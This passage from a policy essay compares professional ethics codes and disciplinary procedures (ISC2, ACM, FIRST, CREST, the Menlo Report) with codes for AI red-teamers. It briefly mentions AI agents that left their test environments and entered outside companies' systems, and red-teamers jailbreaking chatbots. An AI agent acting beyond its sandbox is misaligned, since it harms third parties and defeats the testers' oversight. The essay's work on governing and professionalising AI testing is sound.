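A member who rejects the recommended remedy can have a hearing before ACM's governing Council or, if the chair offers it, a panel of three Council members. The Council decides whether the violation more likely than not occurred, and needs the votes of three-quarters of all its members to act. The president hears any appeal and therefore cannot vote. If the Council had 16 members including the president, it would need 12 votes from the other 15, so four members who disagreed or stayed away could block a penalty.

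The time limit is awkward for AI testing. A developer that paid an extortionist may keep quiet for a year, and a tester may discover only months later that an agent left its test environment. A limit that ran from when the breach was discovered would suit these cases better.

### EthicsfIRST and incident responders

The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) wrote ethicsFIRST for the people who respond when an organisation comes under attack. In an interview for PortSwigger, a member of the group behind the code said that a growing, more professional community needed to write down its unspoken rules. Teams can adopt the code or use it as a template for their own (Richardson, 2021).

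FIRST (2019) sets out 12 duties, none of which is about personal gain. Team members should act only on systems they have authority to access, avoid causing further harm, and collect no more data than the incident requires. They should also follow coordinated disclosure and agree clear timelines with the people affected.

FIRST words every duty in its ethics code, EthicsfIRST, as a "should", which it defines as allowing a team to depart from the duty for valid reasons after weighing the consequences. Transluce's phrase "will generally" allows similar exceptions. EthicsfIRST has no complaints procedure or penalties, so a team that ignores a duty faces only the disapproval of other teams.

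The code's advice on dilemmas is still useful to AI testers. When duties conflict, a responder should consider who will be affected, preferably discuss the choice with a colleague, and choose the course that infringes the code least. If outside pressure prevents this, the responder should record the dilemma and may proceed under protest. AI testers could do the same when an NDA bars them from warning a second developer, and an auditor could later read the record.

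### CREST and testing firms

CREST accredits companies that provide penetration testing, incident response and related services. To be accredited, a company must pass an audit of its quality processes, data handling and technical methods. It must also follow CREST's rules of conduct and renew its commitment every year.

The most detailed rules in the five codes concern permission. Under CREST's code for companies, a member should assess the risks before an assignment, and must document the scope and any exclusions and define what staff should do if the work departs from the plan. Under CREST's code for consultants, a consultant must not exceed the scope in the contract and must challenge in writing any illegal or unethical request from the client.

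CREST says consultants "should" report serious vulnerabilities quickly to the vendor or system owner, balancing the public's need to know against the time needed to respond. But they "must" keep information about clients confidential unless the client agrees or the law requires disclosure. The mandatory rule therefore favours confidentiality when a client ignores a dangerous flaw in its own system.

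CREST also goes further than the AI testers' codes on extortion. Its *Code of Ethics* (2023) bans using bribes and "other unethical inducements, including extortion" to win business "or other advantage". That wording plainly covers a threat to publish unless the developer buys a contract, and it may also cover a demand for a policy change. Consultants must declare personal gains to the client, and they should not expect credit for disclosing a flaw or disproportionate profit from it.

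The code binds people only while they work on a CREST assignment, meaning one whose contract mentions CREST. It does not cover a consultant who jailbreaks a chatbot from an ordinary account in their spare time. CREST's *Complaints Handling Process* (2025) is narrower still, covering complaints against member companies only from clients, potential clients and CREST itself. The same rules apply to complaints against consultants.

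CREST's head of governance investigates complaints, and its chief executive oversees the case. They can demand documents and interview staff, so they are far better able than ISC2 to find evidence that the complainant lacks. They aim to deal with most complaints within eight weeks. All parties may agree to bring in independent experts. CREST can suspend or remove a company, or revoke all of a consultant's CREST qualifications. Appeals go to its International Council, and the managers who made the original decision do not take part.

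### The Menlo Report and research review

The US Department of Homeland Security published the Menlo Report in 2012 as ethical guidance for research on computers and networks. It adapts the Belmont Report, a 1979 statement of principles for research on human subjects. The Menlo Report's four principles are respect for persons, beneficence, justice, and respect for law and public interest.

Researchers should seek informed consent where they can, weigh likely harms against benefits, and plan how to limit any harm that occurs. They have to consider everyone the research could affect, including people who never agreed to take part. Justice requires that the benefits and burdens be shared fairly, and respect for the public interest includes being open about methods and results.

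The Menlo Report has no disciplinary body. Its influence comes from university ethics boards and conference committees that choose to apply it and can withhold approval or reject a paper. Unlike a complaint, an ethics review can happen before a test starts and prevent harm. An independent tester who doesn't need university approval or want to publish at a conference can avoid that review.

| Code | Who is bound | Access and harm | Disclosure of flaws | Personal gain | Complaints | Heaviest penalty |
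|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISC2 | Certified members | Protect society and act legally | 2026 code: report vulnerabilities through proper channels | 2026 code: disclose conflicts and take no improper benefits | From people who claim injury, with limits for each canon; the board decides | Loss of certification |
| ACM | Members, although the code addresses the whole profession | Access with authorisation or when the public good compels it | Tell the appropriate parties about potential problems | No bribes; openness about conflicts | From individuals; the ethics chair decides first, then the Council or a panel | Expulsion |
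| FIRST | Teams that adopt EthicsfIRST | Authorised systems only; no additional harm | Coordinated, with agreed timelines | No separate duty | No procedure | None |
| CREST | Member companies and their consultants, on CREST assignments | Stay within the contract's scope | To the vendor or system owner, subject to client confidentiality | Declare gains; no extortion | From clients, potential clients or CREST; CREST's managers decide | Loss of membership or qualifications |
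| Menlo Report | Researchers whose institutions or conferences apply it | Consent where possible; weigh and limit harm | Openness about methods and results | Fair sharing of benefits and burdens | No procedure of its own | None of its own |
| AI testers' codes | The organisation that adopts the text | Mainly access and independence; few limits during a test | Developer first for most security vulnerabilities, in Transluce's case | No funding that depends on results, in SecureBio's case; nothing on extortion | No formal route reported | Damage to reputation |

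### How much a penalty deters

A threat to withdraw a certificate deters misconduct only if the holder needs the certificate. Suppose a testing firm earns $1,200,000 a year in profit from clients that hire only accredited companies. It could extort $800,000 from a developer, with a 20 per cent chance that the professional body finds out and expels it. If the firm could rejoin after a year, the expected loss would be $240,000, much less than the gain. If expulsion lasted five years, the expected loss would be $1,200,000, more than the gain. A firm whose clients didn't care about accreditation would lose nothing in either case.

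This invented example leaves out prison, lawsuits and conscience, which already deter many people. But it shows why a long exclusion and a good chance of discovery are both necessary.

Loss of reputation can also be a severe penalty in AI testing, because a tester that loses the trust of two or three leading developers may lose most of its work. But a tester can lose that trust by writing an accurate but embarrassing report as easily as by making a threat. A disciplinary body has to identify the rule the tester broke and hear a defence, so it is less likely to punish good work.

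CREST bars its members from publishing anything derogatory to CREST, to an individual or to "the dignity of the industry", and decides at its sole discretion what brings CREST into disrepute. A similar clause in an AI testers' association could discourage members from criticising another firm's weak evaluation, which would deprive the public of some of the scrutiny the association was meant to provide.

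The older codes also differ in who must be told about conflicts of interest. A CREST consultant declares a financial interest to the client, who can then decide whether to hire someone else. Under AEF-1, evaluators disclose conflicts of interest so that readers of their reports can judge the findings. An AI tester needs to inform both the client and the readers, because the developer paying for an evaluation may welcome a conflict that makes the report more favourable.

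### Dangerous outputs, flaws without a fix and agents

Most security codes protect information because it belongs to someone. EthicsfIRST asks responders to obtain permission before collecting data and to destroy it safely afterwards. A model's instructions for making a chemical weapon endanger the public, even though they expose no customer's data and the developer may be glad for the tester to keep them secret. A code for AI testers therefore needs rules about whether to produce such outputs, how much detail to obtain and who may read them. General duties to protect society or avoid harm support these rules, but with only those duties to go on, each tester has to work out the limits alone.

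Reading violent or abusive outputs can harm testers. EthicsfIRST includes a duty to protect a team's physical and emotional health. FIRST wrote it for people dealing with repeated emergencies, but it would also suit testers who spend weeks reading such outputs.

Coordinated disclosure in the older codes assumes that somebody can fix the flaw or that users can protect themselves. Under EthicsfIRST, teams should publish enough detail for users to judge their risk and defend against it. This makes sense when a company can install a patch or disconnect a server, but not when the flaw is a jailbreak of a hosted chatbot. AI testers need a separate rule for flaws that will still be only partly fixed after the embargo ends.

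Agents raise a different problem because professional codes govern people's conduct. CREST makes consultants responsible for individuals working under their supervision, and it would be reasonable to extend this to software acting on their instructions. An explicit clause would be safer, since a tester could otherwise argue that an agent's unexpected decision was nobody's misconduct.

ISC2 and CREST might treat Irregular's accidents differently. ISC2 disciplines members who break its code "intentionally or knowingly", so staff who left a test machine connected to the internet by mistake would probably escape a penalty, unless they knew they had skipped a required check. CREST's rule against exceeding the scope has no such condition, so CREST could act on an honest mistake.

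Victims would find it easier to complain to ISC2 than to CREST. ISC2 would let an injured outsider complain under its first two canons. CREST would not accept complaints from the companies whose systems the models entered, because they had never hired the tester. They could alert CREST, which would then decide whether to bring a complaint itself. An AI testers' code should accept complaints from anyone harmed by a test and should cover negligent as well as deliberate failures of containment.

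### Whether codes change behaviour

The best-known experiment on the ACM code, *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018), found no difference in participants' answers attributable to the code. The researchers asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to respond to 11 short scenarios, each involving an ethical decision at work. They explicitly instructed some participants to consider the code and compared their answers with those of a control group.

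The result gives reason to doubt that publishing a code changes conduct by itself, but it does not rule out a modest effect. If the researchers had divided the 168 participants evenly, and the code had raised the share choosing the better answer to one scenario from 50 to 60 per cent, a standard statistical test would have missed the improvement about three times in four. Combining all 11 scenarios would make an effect easier to detect, but how much easier depends on how similar each person's answers are across scenarios.

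The experiment also measured what people said they would do in an imagined situation, where nobody could gain $800,000 or lose a certificate by choosing badly. Codes may work through training, objections from colleagues, or fear of a complaint, and reading a code once in a survey tests none of these. The study is therefore better evidence against relying on the text of a code than against professional discipline. AI testers' codes so far have little beyond their text, so they are closer to what the experiment tested.

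Records of penalties would help show whether enforcement works, but professional bodies publish few details. ISC2's board decides whether to publish its actions. CREST keeps investigations confidential but may inform third parties after it removes a member. ACM may announce a penalty to its membership but keeps the record of the hearing confidential. Communications of the ACM reported an argument that ACM's central role in computing obliges it to be more open about violations, and ACM's *Disclosure Committee Report* (2023) presented a draft policy on such disclosure.

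CREST investigated allegations that a small number of employees at NCC Group, a British security firm, had breached the code of conduct and an NDA between about 2012 and 2014. According to NCC Group (2021), CREST found no evidence that the company had known about or condoned the activity, or that any of its candidates had gained an unfair advantage in a CREST exam. The company said it accepted CREST's requirements and had already improved its processes.

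The case shows that CREST will investigate a large member and that the member may have to change how it works. It is weak evidence that enforcement protects clients or the public, because it concerned CREST's own exams and confidential material. The outcome came roughly seven years after the conduct ended. ACM's 180-day limit would have excluded such a complaint unless the chair chose to accept it.

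Without regularly published statistics, outsiders cannot tell whether a low number of expulsions reflects good conduct, few complaints or lenient decisions. A professional body for AI testers could publish the number of complaints it received, and the rule involved, the outcome and the time taken for each, without naming the developer or describing the flaw. It could name a tester if it had imposed a serious penalty and the time for an appeal had passed.

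### Whether AI red-teaming should become a profession

A professional body for AI testers could make their pledges enforceable. Members would sign one code, and the body could inspect their records, hear both sides of a dispute and exclude anyone who had made threats or sold information about flaws. An investigator with access to Kraken's and CertiK's messages might have settled much of their dispute.

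Shared membership would also give testers common disclosure terms, so a developer could not avoid those terms by hiring a different firm. Membership could require insurance, as CREST does, so that a company harmed by an agent that strayed outside a test would have a better chance of compensation. Developers could also give more sensitive access to testers who could lose their careers for misusing it.

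Many useful testers would struggle to join, however. An established firm can manage exams, audits and annual fees, but these can keep out a student or someone who tests in the evenings. An exam could also favour people trained in conventional security over those who know about mental health, biology or a less widely spoken language, although AI flaws occur in all these areas.

The greater danger is that developers would use membership to decide whose findings count. They could accept reports only from members, or withdraw safe harbor from everyone else. A researcher without membership who jailbreaks a model from an ordinary account would then seem less like a volunteer and more like an intruder, even if the flaw was real and the report careful. Developers would also be the members' main customers, and could favour whichever professional body demanded the least of developers.

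Professional status does not guarantee safe testing. Some of the worst containment failures of 2026 happened at Irregular, an established firm with leading developers as clients, and at a government institute. Supporters of professionalisation can answer that these are the kinds of organisations a professional body could inspect. Both points are sound, and together they suggest that stricter rules should be based on a tester's access rather than on the label "red-teamer".

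Membership makes the most sense for contracted testers who receive unreleased models, versions without safeguards, or agents with internet access. These testers can do the most damage, and they usually have the income and staff to pass an audit. Uninvited testers should still be free to work without a certificate. Their legal protection should depend on how they behaved, as it does under HackerOne's safe harbor for good-faith AI research, and developers should judge their reports by the evidence.

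Who governs the body would matter as much as its rules. Developers could give advice and supply evidence in complaints, but if they controlled the votes or most of the budget, testers could fear expulsion for an unwelcome finding. Seats for independent researchers and for people affected by AI failures would reduce that risk, as would funding from a fixed levy on developers.

CREST has a lighter status, called Pathway, for companies that are not accredited members. These companies must follow CREST's general rules and can lose the status for a breach, but CREST's formal complaints procedure doesn't cover them, so a dissatisfied client has to approach the company directly. Individual AI testers could receive a similar status for free if they sign a short code. Unlike under Pathway, people harmed by their work could complain to an independent body.
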